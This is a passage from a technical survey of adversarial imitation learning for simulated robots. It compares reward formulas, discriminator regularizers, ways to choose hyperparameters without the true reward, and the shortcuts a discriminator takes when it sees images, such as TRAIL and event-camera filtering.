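| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
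| Walker2d | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Pen | 0.28 | 0.74 | 1.12 | 1.44 |
| Door, program's demonstrations | 0.12 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Hammer, program's demonstrations | 0.16 | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Door, human demonstrations | 0.07 | 0.25 | 2.82 | 3.73 |
| Hammer, human demonstrations | 0.12 | 0.46 | 5.39 | 5.55 |

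Pruning bad options barely changed the best result on most tasks, but it made good results far more common. On Ant, the top tenth of configurations exceeded 18% of the expert's return before pruning and 90% after. Bad options mostly add tuning time, which matters a great deal to someone who can do only a few runs.

### Choices on the policy's side

PPO needed far more environment steps than the three off-policy learners, SAC, TD3 and D4PG (a relative of TD3 whose critic predicts a distribution of returns). Those three performed about equally well overall.

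Observation normalization, which rescales each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, often mattered much more than the reward formula or the learner. This result comes from the second sweep, which excluded PPO and FAIRL, so it compares normalization with the choice among three good learners and three good reward formulas, but not with the choice between on-policy and off-policy learning.

Normalizing with statistics from the demonstrations, normalizing with running statistics from the policy's own data, and not normalizing each worked best on some tasks. Demonstration statistics could do harm, for example, when the expert barely varies an input. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the demonstrations, a policy that is off by 0.5 produces an input of 50, and the discriminator can tell the policy from the expert using that input alone. The program normalized the inputs of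 the policy, critic and discriminator together, so the sweep cannot show which network was responsible for the differences. Blondé and colleagues treated the networks separately, keeping running normalization for the policy and critic but dropping it for the discriminator.

Absorbing states were crucial on tasks where episodes can end early. Without them, GAIL's reward, which is always positive, did much better than the other reward formulas on these tasks, where longer episodes go with better behaviour. This lead disappeared when absorbing states were added, so most of it had come from the reward's sign rather than better imitation. With absorbing states, AIRL's reward was the best on every task where the demonstrations came from a program, and ln D was only marginally worse. FAIRL's reward did badly mainly with off-policy learners. Clipping helped FAIRL's reward significantly and GAIL's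 slightly, but had no effect on the other two.

Several other settings had consistent effects:

- The discount factor was among the most important settings. Values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked on all tasks.
- Larger critics did significantly better, while the size of the policy network hardly mattered.
- On most tasks, it was best never to delete anything from the learner's replay buffer. The discriminator also did best with the largest possible buffer of negatives, so on these tasks the benefit of more data outweighed the lag that old negatives cause.
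- For most batch sizes, one training batch per environment step was the best rate. Processing eight batches together made training two to three times faster with almost no loss in sample efficiency.

Two popular additions helped little. Cloning the expert before adversarial training gave the policy a good start, but its performance usually fell quickly because the critic and discriminator were still random. Replaying expert transitions to the learner brought very small gains, and on Humanoid even one expert transition for every 256 of the policy's own significantly reduced performance. Orsini and colleagues suspect that an overfitted discriminator gives those transitions too much reward. The replay result disagrees with the gains Ren and colleagues found with HyPE, in tests that added random disturbances to the robots. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the disagreement.

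### Choices on the discriminator's side

A plain network with one hidden layer gave the best results on all tasks. AIRL's shaping term made little difference, and its practice of building the policy's action probability into the discriminator hurt results significantly, mostly with SAC.

The form of AIRL's discriminator may explain this result. Its logit is f − ln π(a | s), where π is the current policy. A replay buffer contains actions that the current policy would almost never take. If ln π is −10 for such an action, the logit is f + 10, and the discriminator classifies the action as the expert's unless f has learned to offset the extra 10. AIRL was designed to learn rewards that transfer to new environments, but the sweep did not test this.

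Giving the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped, but states alone did almost as well, which is encouraging for anyone whose demonstrations lack actions.

Spectral normalization ranked first overall among the regularizers, and the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay tied just behind it. The order stayed the same when each regularizer had its best internal settings. The following table gives those settings with the best discriminator learning rate.

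| Regularizer | Best internal setting | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Largest singular value 1 (the only value tried) | 3·10⁻⁵ |
| Gradient penalty | Weight 1; target 1 on most tasks | 3·10⁻⁵ |
| Dropout | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden units | 3·10⁻⁵ |
| Weight decay | 10 | 3·10⁻⁵ |
| Mixup | Blends drawn uniformly | 3·10⁻⁵ |
| Positive-unlabelled loss | η = 0.7 | 10⁻⁶ |
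| Entropy bonus | 0.03 | 10⁻⁶ |
| None | – | 10⁻⁶ |

A weight decay of 10 is milder than it looks because Orsini and colleagues used AdamW, which shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay value, here 0.03% per update. The same value would give a very different penalty in a program that adds squared weights to the loss.

The last three rows share a discriminator learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the best one for the policy. The other regularizers were not very sensitive to this rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low rate acts as a regularizer when nothing else inside the network limits it. This is plausible because the Adam optimizer moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update. Over a million updates, a weight can move about 1 at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and about 100 at 10⁻⁴, so the discriminator is much less able to become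 steep at the lower rate. The entropy bonus also fits this explanation, because at a strength of 0.03 it barely restricts the discriminator, letting the logit on a perfectly separated sample grow to about 33.

### Is a gradient penalty necessary?

Orsini and colleagues' results contradict the claim of Blondé and colleagues that off-policy AIL needs a gradient penalty. They trained 30 agents per regularizer, choosing the learning rate and normalization separately for each and fixing every other setting at its best value from their second sweep. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, agents without any explicit regularizer learned quickly and performed excellently. Blondé and colleagues had seen agents without the penalty collect almost no reward on these four robots and others. Regularization helped on Humanoid and the Adroit tasks, but several regularizers did similarly well there.

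Both observations can be correct. Blondé and colleagues removed the penalty from a single configuration. If its learning rate suited a discriminator with a penalty, that rate was probably far too high for one without.

Blondé and colleagues also used GAIL's reward and a deterministic policy, averaged gradients over 16 parallel workers and stopped after a fixed number of hours, while the configuration that Orsini and colleagues recommend uses AIRL's reward and SAC. One group penalized the slope of D and the other the slope of the logit, so the same penalty target and weight are not equivalent in the two programs. Rerunning Blondé and colleagues' experiments without the penalty, over a range of discriminator learning rates, would show how much of the disagreement the learning rate explains.

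Regularizing the discriminator is not strictly necessary, since a tiny learning rate can also keep it from becoming too steep. But Blondé and colleagues reasonably see the size of the rival study as a sign of how hard the problem is. A practitioner limited to ten runs cannot search for the one learning rate at which an unregularized discriminator works, so a regularizer that works across many learning rates is a sensible precaution, even on tasks that could do without it.

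### Human demonstrations change the ranking

Nearly all AIL papers take their demonstrations from trained agents rather than from people. Orsini and colleagues compared the two sources directly on the door and hammer tasks, and several of the best-performing implementation choices differed between them.

| Choice | Program's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | AIRL's | GAIL's |
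| Discriminator input | States and actions | Better without actions |
| Discriminator size | Not very important | Smaller is better |
| Regularization | Helpful | More important |
| Best regularizer | Spectral normalization among the best | Positive-unlabelled loss |

Human demonstrators may hold the hand still while thinking, so the most common action in a state can be to do nothing, while the useful action is rare. They also decided for themselves when the task was finished, whereas the learner had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it could not match the human state distribution exactly even in principle.

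Orsini and colleagues think this explains the change of reward. Suppose the human demonstrator would already have stopped, and the discriminator assigns D = 0.001 to each of the learner's remaining steps. AIRL's reward for each step is −6.9, a heavy penalty for something the learner cannot avoid. GAIL's reward is 0.001, so those steps barely count. GAIL minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is bounded, while AIRL minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which is not.

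The scores on these tasks measure the environment's reward, which the people were not trying to maximize, and some of the hammer recordings probably show failures. On the hammer task with human demonstrations, the best agent scored more than five times as high as the demonstrations, while a perfect imitator would only have matched their score of 1. The ranking therefore partly reflects which settings help an agent finish the task, and a designer who wants a faithful copy of human behaviour might prefer other settings. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule about human data, but they do show that a configuration tuned on demonstrations from a program needs retuning for human demonstrations.

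### An equal tuning budget for each algorithm

Orsini and colleagues studied only adversarial methods. Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared three of these, GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL, with behavioural cloning and three methods that have no adversary:

- **GMMIL** (generative moment matching imitation learning) rewards a state-action pair for its average similarity to the expert's pairs, minus its average similarity to the policy's own. A fixed formula, called a kernel, measures similarity, so there is no discriminator to train.
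- **RED** (random expert distillation) trains a network on expert data to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Its predictions are good only on data like the expert's, so a small error earns a high reward.
- **DRIL** (disagreement-regularized imitation learning) clones the expert several times and gives +1 where the clones agree and −1 where they don't.

All the methods except cloning used PPO. Each of the seven got 20 trials of automatic tuning on each task. An optimizer proposed new settings based on earlier results and evaluated them by the true return. The demonstrations came from a partly trained SAC agent on four robots in the PyBullet simulator. The scores are averages over five seeds.

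| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| PPO with the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| BC | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| RED | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |

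On all four robots, GMMIL beat every other method except cloning, which beat it on two. Arulkumaran and Lillrank saw no clear order among the rest. Since the adversarial methods were more complicated without being better, their first recommendation was to try non-adversarial methods. Because GMMIL compares every policy sample with every expert sample, it needed 14.5 gigabytes of memory on Hopper, about 25 times as much as GAIL.

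The table supports the recommendation less firmly than it seems. RED and DRIL are also non-adversarial, and both failed completely on HalfCheetah. Blondé and colleagues tried RED with an off-policy learner, and its return levelled off early in every environment. They attribute this to RED's reward function being fixed during training, which makes the reward nearly constant once the agent roughly resembles the expert. On Walker2D, PPO reached only half the demonstrations' return even with the true reward, so the scores there may reflect PPO's performance more than that of the imitation methods.

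GAIL's failure on Hopper may also come from an implementation choice. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used the logit as GAIL's reward and left out absorbing states, which they expected to matter mainly on tasks with a goal to reach. Mostly negative logits early in training favour short episodes, and GAIL's return of 13 would fit an agent that falls over at once. This can't be the whole explanation, because AIRL used the same reward formula and scored 445.

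In later comparisons, GAIL with its accumulated improvements has again been among the strongest methods, and cloning has performed about as well when demonstrations are plentiful. This experiment still supports running cloning first, since it took 18 seconds to train on Hopper, compared with about 44 minutes for GAIL.

### Shared code and fixed episode lengths

Researchers can reduce accidental differences by using the same code. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues built *imitation* (2022), an open-source library with three inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, three imitation learning algorithms and one that learns from preference comparisons. They checked its results against earlier publications, and automated tests cover 98% of the code. Even with this shared code, GAIL and AIRL score very differently on Ant and Walker, so the algorithms are not interchangeable.

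The documentation for the imitation library warns against episodes of varying length under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". Episodes that end early usually end in success or failure, so a rule such as "stop when the robot falls" gives the learner information about the task that the demonstrations did not provide. The library's GAIL implementation raises an error if episodes differ in length, unless the user turns off the check.

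When episodes have a fixed length, a fallen robot stays on the ground until time runs out, so the sign of the reward no longer favours long or short episodes. Absorbing states have much the same effect but let episodes end early, which suits physical robots better. Scores from fixed-length and variable-length versions of a task are not comparable, even when both versions have the same name, such as Hopper.

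### Does implementation matter more than the algorithm?

Arulkumaran and Lillrank began with the suspicion, common in deep reinforcement learning, that implementation details often matter more than a paper's new ideas. For AIL, this is largely true among off-policy methods with a sensible reward. Normalization, the discount factor, absorbing states and the discriminator's learning rate can each make a larger difference than switching from TD3 to SAC or from ln D to the logit. Beating GAIL by 10% under one configuration is therefore very weak evidence that a new reward or regularizer is better.

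The exception is the choice between on-policy and off-policy learning. PPO stayed far behind the off-policy algorithms at the 95th percentile even though the sweep varied every other setting, so tuning does not close the gap. Off-policy learning is therefore the better choice when environment steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot. PPO remains a reasonable choice in a fast simulator.

All of this evidence comes from simulated robots, with inputs such as joint angles and speeds. Chirra and colleagues retested parts of it in 2026 with PPO as the learner. The reward formulas behaved broadly as before, but spectral normalization, with the earlier study's settings, was the worst option for GAIL on the MinAtar games. Both the learner and the kind of task had changed, so we can't tell from the retest which change reversed the ranking.

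The list of settings that matter probably transfers to new problems better than the best values found for them. It makes sense to search over normalization, the discriminator's learning rate together with its regularizer, and the discount factor before trying another algorithm. However, Orsini and colleagues, like Arulkumaran and Lillrank, chose the best configurations using the environment's true reward, which a practitioner with only demonstrations does not have.

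## Choosing hyperparameters when no reward is available

People use imitation learning because they can't write down a reward for the task, yet most papers on it rely on one. Researchers test their methods in simulators with a built-in reward, which they hide from the learner during training. They then use that reward to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rates and penalty weights that training does not adjust. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) call this a major flaw, because anyone who had such a reward could train on it directly.

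### How the true reward flatters sensitive methods

Suppose method A scores 0.8 with any configuration, while method B scores 1.0 with a tenth of its configurations and 0.1 with the rest. A researcher who tries 25 random configurations of B and keeps the one with the highest reward has a 93% chance of finding one that scores 1.0. B then averages 0.94 and looks better than A. A practitioner who can't see the reward and picks one of B's configurations at random gets 0.19 on average.

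Adversarial methods can perform well with only a small fraction of hyperparameter configurations. In Orsini and colleagues' first sweep on Humanoid, only 5% of configurations scored above 0.30 and 1% above 0.79, where 1 is the expert's return. Trying 100 random configurations and scoring them with the true reward gives a 63% chance of finding one in that top 1%, compared with 1% for a single random pick.

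Researchers often use the reward to choose the stopping point as well. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), the tuning program evaluated each configuration ten times during training and kept only the highest average reward.

### Substitutes for the reward

Hussenot and colleagues tested how well other measures can replace the reward. They used the five MuJoCo robots and four tasks for the Adroit hand, with behavioural cloning, a version of AIL close to DAC, and PWIL. For each algorithm and task, they trained 100 random configurations with each of five seeds, which makes 13,500 agents. They then simulated practitioners. Each one drew 25 of the 100 configurations, kept the policy that a given proxy ranked best, and only then looked up its true return. They compared four proxies:

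- **Action error** is the mean squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's in the recorded states. It needs no rollouts.
- **State distance** is the Wasserstein distance between the states in the policy's rollouts and those in the demonstrations, with each coordinate rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.
- **Random network distillation** applies RED's prediction error to the states in the policy's rollouts. Large errors mean that the policy visits unfamiliar states.
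- **Imitation return** is the total learned reward per episode.

State distance was the best proxy for all three algorithms. Using it to select both the algorithm and the settings produced policies that performed about as well as the demonstrator on both groups of tasks. Individual algorithms still performed much worse on the Adroit tasks when their settings were selected with a proxy instead of the true return, so published scores on those tasks can greatly overstate what a practitioner would get.

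Action error did worse, because a policy can copy the expert closely in recorded states and still drift into other states. It also favoured behavioural cloning, which minimizes the same error, even where another algorithm was better. Random network distillation worked well on the MuJoCo robots but poorly on Adroit.

Imitation return was usually worse still. Each AIL run has its own discriminator, so returns from different runs are not on a common scale. Under GAIL's formula, a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere gives a reward of 0.69 per step for any behaviour. A sharper discriminator that outputs D = 0.3 for a fairly good policy gives only 0.36, so choosing the highest return would favour the run whose discriminator learned nothing.

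*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) proposes dividing the agent's learned reward by the expert's, so that errors common to both cancel. This removes differences in scale between runs. But if a GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, the ratio is 1, the same as for a perfect imitator.

State distance also worked as a stopping rule. Using it to choose the best of 20 checkpoints from each run, instead of taking the last, almost always improved the result unless the policy had already nearly solved the task. It made little difference whether the proxies used training demonstrations or held-out ones, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest it may be better to train on all the demonstrations. A small held-out set is still useful for detecting a discriminator that has memorized its training data.

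State distance, like PWIL, needs a meaningful way to compare states. It also ignores actions and the order of states. Chirra and colleagues relied on a Wasserstein distance in the same way when they searched for a reward formula.

### Borrowing settings from another task

A practitioner could instead tune the hyperparameters on a similar task that has a reward. Hussenot and colleagues published results for every pair of tasks, and the table gives averages calculated from them. A score of 1 equals the demonstrator's return.

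| Settings chosen on | Used on | BC | AIL | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | The same task | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| A MuJoCo robot | Another MuJoCo robot | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| An Adroit task | Another Adroit task | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| An Adroit task | A MuJoCo robot | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| A MuJoCo robot | An Adroit task | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

AIL did best when tuned on the task itself and lost the most performance when its settings came from another task. Settings chosen on Hopper scored 1.19 there but 0.12 on Ant and 0.06 on Humanoid. Settings chosen on Humanoid, a much harder task, still scored 0.91 on Hopper. The paper's text says that settings for cloning transfer well from Adroit to the MuJoCo robots but not the other way round, whereas its results show the reverse.

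Averaging over several source tasks helped, but choosing hyperparameters by state distance on the target task still beat transferring settings from all the other tasks in the group. Transfer is therefore more useful for narrowing the search than for replacing it.

### What discriminator loss and accuracy can show

The discriminator's loss and accuracy cost nothing to log, but they can only show that the policy differs from the expert, never that it matches. Let L be the cross-entropy averaged over equal numbers of fresh expert and policy samples. The ideal discriminator's L is ln 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, and any other discriminator's L is higher. It follows that

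divergence ≥ ln 2 − L.

A weak discriminator has a loss near ln 2, about 0.69, and an accuracy near 50% however bad the policy is. This is the most likely explanation for the result of the Klask experiment by Sohm and colleagues. Their loss of about 0.68 after some 5 million steps shows only that the divergence was at least 0.013, out of a maximum of 0.69. A classifier that used only speed could have reached a loss near 0.01, so the discriminator was either weak or frozen too often.

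Even an ideal discriminator can have low accuracy when the policy fails. If a policy matches the expert on all but 2% of its steps, no classifier can exceed 51% accuracy, even if those are the steps on which a robot drops the object. High accuracy is just as ambiguous, since it can come from a bad policy, memorized demonstrations or a harmless difference such as a slight tremor.

Training a new classifier from scratch helps to tell these cases apart. It should train on part of the expert data and fresh rollouts of the frozen policy, and be tested on the rest. If it easily distinguishes expert data from rollouts while the original discriminator's accuracy is near 50%, the original was too weak.

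Probing shows what the discriminator responds to. In Sohm and colleagues' probe, it had a correct but very faint preference for staying near the ball. Varying the commanded speed in the same way would have tested whether it had also learned the difference in speed.

The game results also need careful interpretation. A policy that plays against itself should have a ratio of goals scored to goals conceded near 1 whatever its skill, so GAIL's self-play ratio of 1.14 is weak evidence of poor play, though Sohm and colleagues cite it as such. Better evidence is the share of episodes that ended with a peg in a goal, a serious mistake, which was 20% for GAIL and 16% for a clone of human players. Yet GAIL beat that clone in direct matches, with a ratio of 1.36, perhaps because it moved much faster. Choosing by goals scored would therefore favor GAIL, while choosing by similarity to the computer expert's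 speeds would favor the clone, which stayed within the expert's speed limit on 96% of steps.

### Scores that need no rollouts

AIL collects rollouts anyway, so measuring state distance takes little extra work in a simulator. Testing every checkpoint on a physical robot takes a lot of work, and several papers from 2026 search for scores that can be computed from demonstrations alone. These papers tested policies trained by behavioral cloning, so their results may not carry over fully to AIL.

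The usual score, error on held-out demonstrations, is unreliable. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), choosing the last checkpoint or the one with the lowest validation loss reduced the success rate by 10% to 100% compared with the best checkpoint.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared action error on held-out demonstrations with success in 930 trials of a low-cost arm that had to drop a ball in a basket. The error fell with more demonstrations, but it did not predict which policies trained on the same demonstrations would succeed. The type of policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, because the arm never left its starting position in 96% of them. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, since the demonstrator always moved.

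Validation loss was also a bad stopping rule for the policies that generate actions by removing noise. The loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint in every case, but with enough demonstrations the policies' action error kept falling after that checkpoint, by up to 29%.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by measuring the error only where precision matters, in segments such as grasping and fine alignment, which a vision-language model marks. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.87 with this restriction and −0.61 without it, where −1 is ideal. When the policies differed only in how much data they had learned from, the correlation was +0.90 for the ordinary error, which is almost a backwards ranking, and −0.70 for the restricted error.

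*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) also accounts for the order of mistakes, penalizing early ones more because they make the rest of the recording less relevant. Each predicted action scores 1 if it is about as close to the recorded action as other successful actions in similar states are, and less if it is further away. The method then multiplies the scores along the demonstration and averages the running products. Scores of 1, 1, 0.2, 1, 1 become 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, which average 0.52. If the 0.2 comes last, the average is 0.84.

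In one test, noise spread over the whole task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, while noise only at the step of aligning a lid lowered it by 40. Action error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but the RACE score fell by 1% in the first case and 53% in the second.

Across eight simulated tasks, RACE's rank correlation with success was 0.83 on held-out demonstrations, compared with 0.52 for validation loss. It ranked the best of 12 checkpoints first in 44% of runs and in the top five in 95%, so it is better for shortlisting checkpoints than for choosing the final one. Its rankings also agreed with success in 1,800 trials on real robots. However, these results used scoring settings tuned to each task. With shared settings, the average correlation in simulation fell from 0.80 to 0.69, so using RACE still involves some of the same tuning problem.

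### Adjustments for human demonstrations

Hussenot and colleagues took all their demonstrations from trained agents, so they did not test whether state distance is also the best proxy when the demonstrations are recorded from humans. Several features of human data suggest changes to their recommendations.

When human demonstrations contain long pauses, a state distance computed on them favors policies that stand still. Trimming the pauses first should reduce this bias and can also help training. When Cowling removed the idle lead-in from the training demonstrations, one type of policy went from 2 successes in 40 trials to 34 in 70.

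Human recordings also end when the demonstrator considers the task finished, so the comparison should leave out whatever the learner does after completing it.

Demonstrators also differ in skill. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a policy cloned from the better operators placed a nut on a rod in 66% of trials, compared with 39% for one cloned from the worse operators. Held-out demonstrations from weak operators would favour policies that copy their mistakes, so the held-out set should contain only behaviour worth copying.

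### A selection procedure

1. Hold out a few demonstrations and compute the state distance between them and the training demonstrations. Two finite samples of the same behaviour never match exactly, so this number is a realistic target.
2. Fix the budget before training. For example, train 25 configurations with one seed each, then retrain the best three with five new seeds. The search should start with the settings that matter most in controlled comparisons.
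3. At regular checkpoints, run each policy for at least ten episodes and compute the Wasserstein distance between its states and the held-out ones. Use the same scaling for every run.
4. Choose the configuration with the lowest average distance over the new seeds. The first-round distances are too optimistic for the winners, because part of their lead was luck.
5. Watch rollouts of the shortlisted policies and count specific failures, such as never starting or using extreme actions.
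6. Report the selection rule, the number of configurations and seeds, and whether anyone saw the true reward. If the simulator has one, look at it only after choosing, and report the gap to the best configuration.

A small example shows why the choice of proxy in step 3 matters. An expert cart starts at position 0 and moves one unit per step, so a recording contains the positions 0 to 9. Configuration A copies the expert perfectly except at the starting position, which it never leaves. B always moves 0.6 units per step, and C alternates between moves of 1.5 and 0.5 units.

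| Configuration | Action error on expert states | State distance | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 4.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.16 | 1.80 | 5.4 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 |

The two proxies rank the configurations in opposite orders. Action error ranks A first because A's only mistake affects one recorded state in ten, though that mistake keeps the cart at the start for the whole episode. State distance correctly ranks C first, since only C gets as far as the expert. But C's jerky motion barely affects this distance, even though it could damage a real machine and would be obvious to anyone watching a rollout.

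## Shortcuts the discriminator takes when it sees images

A 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, while a robot's joint angles and speeds usually amount to a few dozen. Many of the extra numbers describe things the policy cannot change, such as lighting, camera position, background or the robot's body. If these differ between expert and learner footage, the discriminator can use them to tell the two apart without judging the behaviour. A GAN's generator could learn to remove such differences because it produces every pixel, but a policy controls only the robot's actions.

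### What one background pixel does to the reward

Suppose one corner pixel is slightly brighter in the expert's videos, and the discriminator uses it to give every learner frame D = 0.01. GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is then 0.01 whether the robot grasps the block or knocks it off the table. Over 200 steps, every behaviour earns 2.0, so no action looks better than another. Using ln D or the logit as the reward does not help, because both are about −4.6 on every frame.

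A real discriminator may have learned something about the task as well as the shortcut. If a better grasp raises the logit of a learner frame at D = 0.01 by 0.5, a logit reward also rises by 0.5, while GAIL's reward rises only from 0.010 to 0.017. But the shortcut also slows further learning about the task. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a learner frame's logit equals D, so it is a fiftieth as large at D = 0.01 as at D = 0.5.

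The problem can get worse as the policy improves, because once the learner moves like the expert, only the irrelevant differences remain.

### Task-relevant adversarial imitation

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this failure on simulated robot arms. People steered the arm through 100 demonstrations of each task, and the discriminator received single frames without actions. Each evaluation episode lasted 200 steps and earned one point for every step on which the task was solved, so the scores range from 0 to 200 and are not success rates.

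GAIL learned to lift a block that was alone on the table, but it failed at stacking and insertion. Behavioural cloning only partly solved lifting and failed at the other tasks. An off-policy learner with the true reward and the demonstrations also solved only lifting, so a good learned reward can be more useful than a true reward given only on success.

The clearest evidence comes from adding two irrelevant blocks to the lifting task. The GAIL discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks stood at the start of the 100 demonstrations. When the learner's training episodes also started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, the discriminators could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart. GAIL with early stopping, a variant described below, did much better with this change, even though the evaluation still used new positions.

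General regularizers are poorly suited to this problem because the discriminator has to locate the red block to judge whether the robot is lifting it, and a network that can do that can also detect the other blocks. Spectral normalization improved GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when the extra blocks were present.

The proposed method, TRAIL, adds a constraint based on two sets of frames, one from the expert's episodes and one from the learner's, that differ only in irrelevant ways. The simplest choice is the first ten frames of each episode, when nobody has yet done much of the task. The discriminator maximizes

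G(expert, learner) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(early expert, early learner),

where G is the usual sum of ln D over expert frames and ln(1 − D) over learner frames. The bracket equals 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly and 0 otherwise. While it equals 1, training on the early frames runs in reverse and pushes the discriminator towards wrong answers. When accuracy drops below a half, the extra term switches off.

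To see why the constraint removes a shortcut, suppose the logit is w·(task progress) + v·(background), where the background is +1 in expert footage and −1 in learner footage. Task progress is zero in every early frame, so any positive v classifies all the early frames correctly. The constraint therefore pushes v close to zero, and the discriminator has to classify later frames by task progress, without anyone having to list the irrelevant features in advance.

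TRAIL also uses actor early stopping, which ends the learner's training episodes before they contain much successful behaviour. It restarts an episode when the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. Success then remains common in the expert's data and rare in the learner's, so the discriminator can still use it to identify the expert. The drawback is that the discriminator no longer compares the expert with the policy's full behaviour, so the training objective is no longer an exact match between their occupancy measures.

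With early stopping alone, GAIL reached human performance at lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another cube with one of the two arms. A fixed stopping time could also work well, but the best time differed between tasks. On the four main tasks, TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level, while GAIL with early stopping did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion.

The next table gives the best average score in the first 12 hours of training on the lifting task. Both methods use early stopping, so they differ only in the constraint.

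| Scene | Method | With image augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | GAIL | about 165 | about 115 |
| One block | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Two extra blocks | GAIL | about 30 | about 5 |
| Two extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, neither augmentation nor the constraint was enough alone. The discriminator can probably satisfy the constraint by memorizing details of individual early frames and still use the shortcut on later frames. Augmentation makes this memorization harder.

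TRAIL still scored higher than the demonstrators when the expert's gripper had a different colour from the learner's, while GAIL with early stopping got worse.

The method depends on choosing frames that contain no task information. Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well on two tasks, and performance fell gradually with more frames, presumably because later frames already show purposeful movement. Footage of a random policy in both settings worked about as well, but collecting it requires access to the expert's setup. The constraint also cannot remove a difference that appears only later in an episode, such as a human operator's habit of pausing before a grasp. All experiments were in simulation.

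Żołna and colleagues also trained a policy with a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame, as a discriminator with a perfect shortcut would assign. SQIL uses the same rewards, and the policy could learn something from them because the replay buffer contained demonstrations. It reached about half of TRAIL's score on plain lifting and less than 5 points with the extra blocks. When a GAIL run makes some progress, the reason may therefore be the demonstrations in the buffer rather than anything the discriminator learned about the task.

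### Changing the images before the discriminator sees them

Data augmentation randomly changes the brightness, colour, cropping or rotation of both sets of images, which makes the original difference between them harder to detect. If every expert image has an average brightness of 0.6 and every learner image 0.5, brightness alone separates them perfectly. After each image's brightness is shifted by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, the two ranges mostly overlap, and the best classifier based on brightness is right only 58% of the time.

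Image augmentations should match the visual mismatch they are meant to correct. For a lighting mismatch, Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, found that changing only the brightness worked much better than a broad mixture of brightness, colour and geometric changes, which introduced too much variation for efficient learning. Augmentation can also remove information the task depends on. For example, randomising colours is harmful if the robot must pick up the red block and leave the blue one.

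*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed formula to remove most of the appearance information from images. Its method, Eb-LAIfO, imitates an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. It compares the logarithm of each pixel's brightness in two consecutive frames and outputs +1 for a large increase, −1 for a large decrease and 0 otherwise. If a pixel goes from 40 to 60 in bright light and from 20 to 30 in dim light, the logarithm changes by 0.41 both times, so the output is the same. The method also shifts one frame by a pixel, which keeps the edges of stationary objects visible.

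Tests of the method used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run up to 1,000. The scores are averages over five seeds after 500,000 steps. C-LAIfO, described below, is the 2024 method of Giammarino and colleagues.

| What differs between expert and learner | Eb-LAIfO | C-LAIfO |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 858 | 441 |
| Floor | 603 | 123 |
| Full mismatch | 898 | 203 |

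Part of this lead comes from faster learning, since C-LAIfO averaged 509 under a full mismatch after two million steps in its own paper. On a simulated hand that also received a task reward, Eb-LAIfO did better at hammering, but C-LAIfO did better at opening a door under different lighting, scoring 150 to Eb-LAIfO's 111. Ramazzina and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks where motion matters more than appearance. It would probably struggle to tell a red block from a blue one of similar brightness.

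### Features that hide where the footage came from

When the expert has a different body or is filmed from a different viewpoint, no simple filter makes the images match. The discriminator can instead use learned features that contain as little information as possible about the source of the footage.

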